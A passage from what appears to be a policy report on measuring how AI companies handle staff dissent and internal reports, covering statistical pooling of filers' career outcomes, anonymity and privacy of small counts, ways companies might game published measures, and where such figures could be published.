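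Small numbers are a bigger problem for the check on filers' careers. Suppose each filer is equally likely to do better or worse than similar colleagues in the following year. Three filers would all do worse by chance one time in eight, so a company with only three could not tell whether filing had hurt their careers. An outside body could do much better by pooling the results of several companies. With 20 filers, 15 or more would do worse by chance only about 2% of the time. Five companies with 10,000 eligible staff between them would produce 20 filers in about three years at the NRC's DPO rate, and sooner with a procedure like non-concurrence. Pooling would hide which company was responsible, but it would show whether the industry has a problem. With or without pooling, the comparison should start from each filer's rating before the dispute.

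Publishing small numbers can also expose people. If a company of 300 reported one filing and one departure, anyone in the office could identify the filer. Publishing three-year totals and withholding results for groups below ten people would help. The careers check requires names, so an outside auditor would have to see personnel records and release only the pooled result. The check can't cover people who report anonymously, and a company shouldn't discourage anonymity to make it work. AIWI suggests publishing the share of reports that are anonymous as a sign of trust, since staff who feel safe have less reason to hide their names.

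Companies may try to game any published measure. They could press staff to answer favorably, as some managers allegedly did at Hanford, or survey them just after paying good bonuses. An outside body can reduce this by choosing the survey dates and keeping the questions the same. It can't stop a company from talking people out of filing, or from recording a formal objection as an informal chat. Asking staff in the survey what they did about any serious disagreement would reveal some of these cases.

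Companies will have less reason to suppress filings if nobody holds a high count against them. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US public companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This doesn't prove that reporting prevented the fines and lawsuits, since well-run companies may have both better channels and fewer violations. But it is a good reason not to rank AI companies by how few reports they receive. Setting a target for more reports, however, would only encourage trivial ones.

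Counts and decision times would be the easiest to start with, since many companies elsewhere already publish counts. Anthropic could put both in the risk reports that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for, because the policy also has a procedure for external review. The careers check would be the hardest to arrange, and even the NRC's 2010 audit did only part of it.
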